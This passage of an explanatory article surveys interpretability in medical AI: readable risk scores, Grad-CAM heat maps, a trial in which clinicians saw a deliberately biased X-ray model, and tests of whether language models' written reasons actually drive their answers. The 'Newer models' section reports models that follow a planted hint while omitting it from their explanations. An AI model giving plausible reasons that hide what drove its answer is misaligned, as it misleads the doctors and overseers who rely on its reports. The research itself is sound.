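A readable model shows exactly how it makes its predictions, but another model may fit the same data equally well using different reasoning. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) illustrate this in *Machine learning in medicine* with the wolf and husky pictures, where two models can be equally precise even though one relies on snow. They conclude that accuracy tests should be combined with interpretability, so that people can find the model whose reasoning will fail in other settings.

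Correlated variables are a common reason that different scores can be equally good. Ustun and Rudin found that RiskSLIM's optimization problem has multiple best solutions when several variables carry nearly the same information. The program can prove that no score beats the one it returns, but a score that uses different findings may be just as good. Doctors who compared two such scores might conclude that researchers disagreed about the disease, when the data could not separate the variables.

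Correlation affects curves in the same way. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a variable and retraining will change the curves of correlated variables. This matters for the asthma repair because the data also recorded wheezing and chronic lung disease, which many people with asthma have. If a developer removed asthma from the data and retrained the model, the curves for those conditions could absorb some of its effect. The model would then still underestimate the same patients' risk, but there would be no asthma graph to show it. Editing the finished graph avoids retraining, but some of the effect may already be in the other curves. A developer can check by comparing the predicted risks of patients with and without asthma after the repair.

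Rudin's argument is also stronger when several models predict about equally well, because hospitals can then choose one that doctors can read and lose little accuracy. But they cannot treat that model's terms as the list of things that matter in the disease.

### Curves and causes

Readable models make that mistake easier. A graph of risk against age looks like a medical finding, and Caruana and colleagues admit that it is tempting to interpret their graphs causally. On the age graph, pneumonia risk jumps at 67 and again at 86. They suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity or health insurance, and that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, though it may also be an artefact of the model. The graph shows exactly what the model has learned in either case, and only further data could determine whether the second jump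 is real.

*FlagGAM* (2026), which presents an additive model built from readable rules, similarly warns that the learned rules may reflect bias, measurement artefacts or the sampling method. It advises against treating them as causal or diagnostic thresholds unless experts in the field have validated them.

The seizure score needs the same careful interpretation. Its points indicate how likely a seizure is given certain findings. They are no reason to think that suppressing periodic discharges with a drug would lower the risk by the equivalent of one point, and they don't automatically apply to other outcomes. In October 2026, *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examined whether the score is related to recovery and death in critically ill patients. The small, retrospective study found associations but concluded that doctors should not use the score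 by itself to predict either outcome.

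## Chest X-rays: heat maps that did not protect clinicians from a biased model

The pneumonia and seizure models used variables that doctors could already name, but a chest X-ray enters a model as a grid of pixels. Researchers therefore usually train a deep neural network on the whole image and explain its outputs afterwards. A common explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the output. A heat map takes seconds to look at, and regulators hoped such explanations would help clinicians notice when a model goes wrong.

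### From a network to a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method behind many of these maps. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image in a series of layers. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers for how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image. One filter may respond to curved edges and another to a certain texture.

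Suppose the network has given an X-ray a score y for pneumonia. Grad-CAM first calculates a gradient for every cell of every feature map, which is the rate at which y would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map Aᵏ, which gives that feature map a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Finally, it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

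heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The software stretches this grid over the X-ray and colours it. The grid was 14 by 14 in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, so on an X-ray 40 centimetres wide, each cell would be almost 3 centimetres across.

A made-up network with two feature maps of four cells each shows what the heat map leaves out. The first feature map has a 4 in the top left cell, the second has a 2 in the bottom right cell, and all other cells are zero. If the weights are 0.5 and −1, the totals are 2 at the top left and −2 at the bottom right. The heat map shows only one bright patch at the top left, so the reader doesn't learn that something at the bottom right counted against pneumonia. The reader also can't tell which filter responded at the top left, because the sum merges them all. A patch over the lower lung looks the same whether the filter responded to infected tissue, the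 edge of the heart or the grain of the image.

Gradients can also double-count the effect of a combination. In the made-up risk score 2a + b + 3ab, a patient with both findings (a = b = 1) scores 6. The gradient is 5 for a and 4 for b, which add up to 9, because both include the 3 points that are added only when the findings occur together. Two regions of an X-ray that matter only in combination cause the same problem.

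Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM's heat maps were faithful to the network by covering patches of an image and recording how much the network's score changed. The maps agreed only weakly with these changes. Their rank correlation averaged 0.254 over 2,510 everyday photographs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An older method, Guided Backpropagation, reached 0.168.

### Does the map depend on the model?

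A heat map can look right without depending on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without a trained model. Some of the heat maps looked strikingly similar to that output. On a chest X-ray, a map of this kind would trace the heart and ribs whatever the model had learned, and could easily convince a doctor.

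They proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and remade the map after each layer. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that stays the same in either test cannot explain what the network learned.

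The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results. After several layers had lost their learned parameters, the map's positive and negative signs no longer matched the original, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a sound explanation.

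Later work suggests that these tests are less decisive than they first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and data. Guided Backpropagation, for example, passes a modified version of the tests that uses pictures of several objects, only one of which determines the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that maps made from random noise easily score well on the parameter test. Passing is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Grad-CAM passed the original tests, but that result may not hold in medicine. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of the field, cites work on chest X-rays in which Grad-CAM often failed on reproducibility or sensitivity to changed parameters.

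### Does the map find the disease?

Doctors would more naturally check whether the bright area covers the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. Of seven heat-map methods, Grad-CAM generally came closest, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6 percent worse than the benchmark group's. Relative to that group, it did worst on lung lesions (76.2 percent worse) and best on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung (56.1 percent better). The gap was largest for small findings and complex shapes, as expected from a coarse grid.

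The model detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the heat map fell on the device only 35.7 percent of the time. The map may have been wrong, or the model may have relied on something else that patients with devices have in common, in which case a faithful map should miss the device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily tell whether the model or the map is at fault.

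Changing the image can help separate the two. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, studied vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. They divided each X-ray into 256 patches, greyed out one patch at a time, and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They compared the results with heat maps made from attention weights. For three versions of a medical model called MedGemma, patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less to the answer, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.17. On another dataset the correlations were about 0.06. In both cases, the heat map would have given a doctor almost no information about which parts of the X-ray the answer depended on.

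Sadanandan and Behzadan used two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM as controls and report that both passed the location tests. The controls differed less from the attention maps than this result suggests, because one control and the best attention map each placed about 21 percent of their total weight inside the radiologists' outlines.

The outcome of such a test also depends on how researchers hide part of an image. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed patches from breast MRI scans in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell, with a lower score meaning a faster fall. When they replaced the patches with black, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as removing patches at random (0.355). The black was darker than anything in the real scans, so the model may have been responding to the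 black itself. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network's calculation, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512. The model was right only 57 percent of the time across three classes, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate models. Most of the maps for malignant cases highlighted the lesion, but their scores differed considerably, so a map that highlights the lesion isn't necessarily faithful.

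### The trial with 457 clinicians

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each reviewed up to nine online vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

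The clinicians saw two vignettes without AI, then six with a model's ratings of the three diagnoses, and finally one with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist. Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

The researchers had built the bias in on purpose. One model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they had trained it to predict age and presented its output to the clinicians as a rating for pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and areas outside the lungs. The maps seem to have been at least roughly faithful, because they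 pointed to the bones and the model did rely on signs of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the fault to be obvious.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| | Ratings alone | Ratings with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
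| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heat maps made a difference of 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial doesn't exclude a modest benefit or a small harm. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would offset less than two thirds of the fall seen without heat maps. Most of that fall came from lower specificity, as clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. The gain with the standard model is also uncertain, since the two intervals overlap widely.

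To benefit from the map, a clinician had to know that the colours mark what the rating depends on, notice that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, and then ignore the rating when judging the patient. The accuracy figures don't show which of these steps people failed at. One likely reason for the failures is that nearly 67 percent of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, as Healthcare Dive reported, so they had little reason to inspect a map for signs of bias. The researchers suggest that clinicians may need training with heat maps, or that written descriptions might work better.

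The trial took place online, its participants were younger than average, and radiologists might have read the maps better. But clinicians like those in the trial do decide on treatment, and the faults were cruder than most real ones. A real model might combine signs of disease with signs of age, and its map would then cover both the lungs and the bones.

### Other studies of clinicians

A smaller experiment, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), recorded where 19 intensive-care physicians looked in a simulated ward. They chose doses of two drugs before and after seeing an AI recommendation, which was sometimes deliberately unsafe. Each recommendation came with four explanations, such as a list of important variables. The physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations against 704), but most of the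 increase went to the recommendation itself. The explanations averaged 94 fixations each with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, and the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of particular explanations did not correlate with how much the physicians had looked at them. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys such as one described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. In another study in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs with 82.5 percent accuracy alone, 87.7 percent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

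A positive result can depend on which advice the clinicians received. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit, but the study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, an explanation that makes people follow advice more often will help, even if it would also make them follow bad advice.

### How specialists found the COVID-19 shortcuts

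Heat maps have been more useful to people who audit models. Early in the pandemic, researchers reported models that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) showed that such models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease.

Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* describes how the researchers first ran the models on new datasets and saw performance drop. They then used heat maps to look for the cause. Some highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The researchers also edited images by hand and used generative networks, which transform an X-ray to bring out the features that separate one class from the other. The models' shortcuts included the patient's position and the letter that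 marks the right side of the body. If the positive and negative images come from different hospitals, the style of that letter can reveal the hospital and therefore the label.

Unlike the clinicians in the *JAMA* trial, DeGrave and colleagues already suspected a shortcut, could compare many images, and could change an image and run the model again. A clinician has one patient, one map and no way to test a suspicion. Selvaraju and colleagues had similar advantages when they trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in photographs. Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles, and they found that 78 percent of their pictures of doctors showed men and 93 percent of those of nurses showed women. After they balanced the training pictures by gender, accuracy on a separate test set rose from 82 to 90 percent.

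Prior suspicion of a shortcut seems to matter even for specialists. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on planted shortcuts and tested three types of explanation. All three were ineffective when the user did not know what the shortcut was, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Heat maps could also wrongly suggest a shortcut in a model that had none. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to measure how well explanations reveal shortcuts and was more optimistic about some methods. But a letter in the corner of an X-ray is an easy shortcut to recognise, because anyone who sees it highlighted knows that it isn't a sign of disease.

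### Should clinicians get explanations at all?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explaining individual decisions to clinicians is a "false hope". People want such explanations to create trust, provide transparency and reduce bias, but they thought current methods were unlikely to do any of this for a particular patient. A heat map doesn't show what the model responded to in the bright area, so the doctor has to guess, and will probably guess something medically sensible. The three researchers recommended thorough testing of models, including on patients from elsewhere, as a more direct route to safety. Babic and colleagues made a related argument the same year, calling the false impression of knowing how an opaque model works "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*).

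Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, revisit such criticisms and defend the field. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, give arguments on both sides. In favour of explainability, they describe a model of deaths in intensive care that used a visit from a priest as a strong predictor that a patient would soon die. This predictor works only until the hospital changes how priests visit, and someone has to look inside the model to see the danger. Abgrall and colleagues add that doctors can't easily take responsibility for decisions based on a model they don't understand. On the other side, they warn that explanations may make doctors overconfident and less able to catch a model's major errors.

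The *JAMA* trial supports Ghassemi and colleagues' case against explaining decisions about individual patients. The argument from responsibility does little to justify heat maps, because a doctor who follows a biased model despite seeing a heat map that highlights the patient's bones is no better able to take responsibility. But the case against explaining single decisions doesn't rule out examining a model across many patients, which is how a developer can find a fault like the one involving the priest's visit. In the COVID-19 study, testing on new datasets revealed that something was wrong, and heat maps and edited images helped show what it was.

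### Teaching models to use what experts use

Instead of relying on clinicians to notice a bad heat map, developers can try to train the model to use the right part of the image. In explanation-guided training, experts mark the relevant region of each training image, and the training program minimises

prediction error + λ · (mismatch between the heat map and the marked region)

where λ sets how much the mismatch counts. The danger is that the program may find parameters that improve the heat map without changing what the model relies on.

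Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. They added shortcuts that indicated the correct label to varying degrees: a coloured square in the corner, a matching background, or a tint over the whole picture. They trained some models with a penalty on the heat map, as in the formula, and others with additional copies of the pictures that showed only the clothing.

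The heat-map penalties raised the share of the map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and did more to make the models rely on the clothing. Neither approach reliably made the explanations more faithful. In one setting with a strong corner shortcut, combining methods improved accuracy and moved the heat maps onto the clothing, but made the maps less faithful. The original maps had been faithful because they showed the square, and Dembinsky and colleagues think the new maps had shifted further towards the clothing than the model's behaviour had.

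These pictures were synthetic, but the corner square resembles a letter on an X-ray, and the tint resembles a difference between scanners. Training on the clothing alone worked best when the shortcut was separate from the object, and less well when the shortcut was the tint. Cropping X-rays to the lungs should remove the letter, but it would not remove all signs of age, because the ribs lie over the lungs in the image.

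Another option is to adjust the explanation without changing the model. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that recommends insulin doses. Its program fits a list of contributing factors to the model's outputs, much as LIME does, but adds a penalty when the list breaks rules drawn from guidelines and doctors' advice. Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with the system's help, senior clinicians changed little, and both groups felt more confident.

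The rules made the explanations agree better with doctors' own reasons, but Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using that agreement to test faithfulness. For example, if the insulin model gave a dangerously high dose for a medically wrong reason, the penalty would push that reason out of the explanation, and the doctor would see a list of sensible reasons for the dose.

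## Medical language models: convincing reasons that may not drive the answer

The insulin model needed a separate program to write its list of reasons, but a large language model can write its own. Such a model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Given a patient's case, it can give a diagnosis and a paragraph on why it fits. The paragraph is easier to use than a heat map because it names specific findings.

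But the paragraph is another output of the network, and it may not describe how the network reached the diagnosis. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

Models often write their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The written steps become part of the input for everything that follows, so they can influence the answer, but the question alone may already determine it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) note in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that products often hide the chain from users or show them a summary, sometimes from a smaller model.

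*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning can be complete and medically correct without having caused its answer. A doctor therefore cannot tell whether the reasoning is faithful by reading it more carefully, and researchers have to intervene to test it.

### Deleting the reasons one at a time

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six language models 150 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection based on the American medical licensing exam. Each model returned its reasoning, the clinical concepts it relied on and an answer. The researchers then deleted one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. They counted a concept as causal if the answer changed, and scored each explanation as

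score = cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer / all cited concepts

Only 23.3 percent of the cited concepts were causal by this test, though the scores listed for the six models average 25 percent. The score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them in plausible medical language.

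One of their examples is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further examination would most likely find. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, reasoning that the girl had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can affect the heart and the parathyroid glands. It cited five concepts:

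| Cited concept | Answer after deletion |
|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Same |
| Heart defect | Changed to a sign of blocked intestine |
| Mother's substance use | Same |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed |

The score is 3/5, or 0.60, and Bolla and colleagues treat the facial features and the mother's substance use as justifications added afterwards. But the model inferred DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands itself, and the case description mentions neither, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted. The answer might also have changed by chance. When the researchers reworded the whole question in three ways meant to preserve its content, GPT-4o-mini gave a different answer to one of them.

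Harmless rewording provides a baseline for the study. If it changes the answer as often as deleting a concept does, a changed answer is weak evidence that the deleted concept mattered.

| Model | Correct answers | Answer changed after deletion | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 33% | 14% |
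| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 28% | 51% |

For DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, deletions changed the answer more than twice as often as rewordings, so many of the deleted concepts probably affected the answer. For three of the other models, rewordings changed the answer at least as often as deletions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewordings and may have altered some details, which would make the rewording baseline too high.

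Unstable answers could also explain why wrong answers scored better. A program that picks one of five options at random would change its answer after a deletion four times out of five, so it would score 0.8 without using anything in the question. A model that is close to guessing will likewise score high and often be wrong. The data fit this explanation, since scores were higher on questions where a model's answers were less consistent over ten repeats (a rank correlation of −0.466). MedGemma scored 0.90 on the questions where it was least consistent.

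### When either finding is enough

Deletion can also miss reasons that a model used. Suppose a model diagnoses heart failure if a patient has swollen legs or fluid in the lungs, and this patient has both. The explanation correctly cites both findings. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the diagnosis, because the other is enough, so the explanation scores 0.

The table compares four possible models that all diagnose this patient with heart failure and give the same explanation:

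| What the model uses | Delete legs | Delete fluid | Delete both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either finding is enough | Same | Same | Changed | 0 |
| It needs both findings | Changed | Changed | Changed | 1 |
| Swollen legs only | Changed | Same | Changed | 0.5 |
| Neither finding | Same | Same | Same | 0 |

The model that uses only the legs scores higher than the one that can use either finding, even though half of the legs-only model's explanation is wrong. The score also doesn't distinguish a model that can use either finding from one that uses neither, because only deleting both findings at once reveals that difference.

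*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes the same problem for experiments on the internals of neural networks. If either of two causes is enough to produce an effect, removing only one changes nothing, so researchers can be sure of finding every cause only if they test every combination. Five cited concepts have 31 combinations, so testing them all for six models and 150 questions would take about 28,000 queries, which is feasible.

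Redundancy is likely in exam questions, since a textbook case often contains several clues to the same disease. It should lower scores most on easy questions, where Bolla and colleagues found the lowest scores. MiniMax scored 0.035 on questions that most of the models got right and 0.382 on the hardest ones. But only 23 questions counted as hard, and guessing could have raised the scores on those. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that deletion may leave redundant clues in place, and recommend deleting several concepts together in future. Until someone does, we cannot infer from the 23.3 percent how many of the cited reasons were false.

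Some of the low scores may still reflect unfaithful reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models can answer from what they learned in training even when the question no longer contains the necessary information. If a model gives the same diagnosis after every relevant symptom is removed from the question, an explanation that attributes the diagnosis to those symptoms is wrong.

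### Measuring reasons that the model leaves out

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, had developed a more careful test. They used GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question, including ones the explanations never mentioned, and to rewrite the question without one of them while keeping the rest the same. They then collected 50 answers to each version. The effect of a concept is the shift in the distribution of answers,

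effect = Σ P′(y) · log(P′(y) / P(y))

where P(y) is the share of answers choosing option y for the original question and P′(y) is the share after the rewrite. Suppose a model chooses option A 90 percent of the time and option B 10 percent, and after the rewrite chooses A 60 percent and B 40 percent. The effect is 0.31 with natural logarithms. A test that asked once before and once after would often miss this, because A is still the most likely answer.

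Matton and colleagues also measured how often the explanations presented each concept as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the concepts' effects on the answers. A score of 1 means that the citation rate rises in proportion to the effect. On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The intervals are wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the order of the three models is uncertain.

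One question asks how best to manage the long-term condition of a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight, and refuses food and fluids. Of the concepts in the question, her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations cited it. Almost all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10. A test that deletes only the cited concepts could not have detected this omission.

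The method still changes one concept at a time, so it would measure an effect of zero for both findings in the heart failure example. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these two studies are small or old, but in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model had to support every reasoning step with an exact quotation from the question, so that the researchers could delete the quotation and see whether the answer changed. It changed for only about 10 percent of the steps. Afolabi and colleagues call this figure a lower bound because the test misses interactions between steps.

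They also report that deletions helped more often than they harmed, and take this as a sign of unfaithfulness. But they calculated the rate of help only over questions the model had first answered wrongly (just eight for ChatGPT-5) and the rate of harm only over those it had first answered correctly. Over all questions, deletions lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points.

Their best evidence comes from a test in which they added a hint to each question that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74 to 85 percent of the time. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. Redundancy does not justify these omissions, because adding the hint changed most of the answers and so must have helped cause them. Similarly, a doctor who types in a suspected diagnosis might get it back with medical reasons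 that don't mention the suggestion, although the study tested only blunt hints.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose developers have since released stronger ones. Three of the study's seven datasets were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. A model would judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. The researchers then picked another patient from the dataset who differed in at most two characteristics, such as age and type of chest pain. A second language model predicted the first model's answer for that patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

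The measure is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests the explanations contained some information about the model that an outsider could not work out from its answer.

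An explanation that gives redundant reasons can score well on this test. If the heart failure model's explanation was that either finding was enough, the second model could correctly predict the same diagnosis for a patient with only one of them. But predicting outputs for similar patients tests only output fidelity. The predictions also came from language models, and doctors might use the explanations less well.

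Some explanations made the predictions worse. Between 5 and 15 percent led all five predicting models to the wrong answer, with rates of 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Larger models were not consistently more faithful once they passed a modest level of ability. Written reasoning may also become less complete as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining makes models better at reasoning without writing the steps down.

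### Reports on missing tests in dementia

Language models also explain the outputs of other models, and researchers can then compare the text with a calculation they can rerun. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) studies a neural network that predicts whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The network uses MRI measurements, a PET scan for amyloid (a protein that builds up in the disease), spinal fluid, one gene, cognitive tests and demographic data. An attribution method scores each type of data, and a language model turns the scores into a short report for a doctor.

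Many patients have not had all of these tests, so Kamalov took 307 people with complete records, hid every combination of their scan, spinal fluid and gene data, and later restored it. If a report stated that a PET scan would not change the assessment, Kamalov could restore the scan and check whether the predicted risk moved by at least 10 percentage points. The combinations matter because the spinal fluid test also measures amyloid, so a PET scan may add little for a patient who has had that test and a lot for one who has not.

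Between 12 and 23 percent of the total attribution went to missing data. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution and considers it unfaithful, which is debatable. Most of the methods tested fill a gap with a substitute, such as the average value, which can affect the output. Attribution to the substitute may therefore describe the calculation correctly. The mistake is presenting this attribution in a report as evidence from the patient's own scan.

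Kamalov had four language models write 51,200 reports on 40 of the patients. When the instructions didn't mention missing data, reports from the three open-weight models mentioned 48 percent of the gaps. When the instructions named the gaps, this rose to 88 percent, and the share of claims that used missing data as evidence fell from 2.1 to 0.1 percent. But claims about whether a missing test would change the prediction were correct only 27 to 41 percent of the time, which is below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

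A checking program then returned each false claim with the reason it was false, for up to three rounds. This raised the accuracy of those claims to 69 percent for the open-weight models and 99.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 99.9 percent shows that Claude Sonnet 5.5 can apply corrections, but the program needed the restored data to produce them, and a doctor deciding whether to order the scan would not have that data. A hospital could instead run the network on a range of likely scan results and report how often the prediction changes.

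### Do written reasons help the reader?

The best experiment on clinicians is in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI. The others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

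| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with no AI, in points | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 81% | 75% | 94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(For the list, the last three rows refer to the diagnosis at the top of it.) The radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues think it helped them judge when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did reject wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis, so the reasoning did not clearly help people catch errors. Faulty reasoning also did not make the radiologists more suspicious of a correct diagnosis.

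The step-by-step format may have helped partly because its advice was more accurate. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. When it gave a list, its top diagnosis was right in 65 percent. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for these differences, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. The wrong diagnoses were GPT-4's ordinary mistakes, whereas the bias in the *JAMA* trial of heat maps was planted. The study did not test whether GPT-4's reasoning was faithful.

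Lay readers have less medical knowledge with which to check an explanation. Afolabi and colleagues had five doctors and ten lay people rate the three models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The doctors rated ChatGPT-5 highest for accuracy and completeness, while the lay readers liked all three models about equally. Lay readers also found ChatGPT-5's replies harder to understand when the doctors rated them more accurate and complete. The groups were small and rated whole replies, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of the reasons alone. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite more direct evidence from studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

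Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking models for reasons, because step-by-step text resembles human thought and so encourages users to defer to the model. This advice goes too far for specialists, since the radiologists who saw such text did better than those without AI and rejected most of the wrong diagnoses. A more practical proposal, from Herrewijnen and colleagues, is to treat the reasons as arguments for a person to assess. In their medical example, the model sets out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and the doctor decides.

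A model's stated reason can be useful if the reader can check it. If a model writes that a tumour contains calcium, a radiologist can look at the scan, and the observation is useful whether or not it influenced the model's answer. But checking the stated reasons would not reveal that a hint in the question had changed the answer.

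## Colon cancer: a pattern found by a model and learned by pathologists

Radiologists can check whether a tumour contains calcium because they already know what calcium looks like on a scan. But a model trained only on images and outcomes may rely on a pattern that nobody has named. Researchers then have to find the pattern and teach people to see it before anyone can check for it. A team at Google and the Medical University of Graz in Austria tried this with colorectal cancer.

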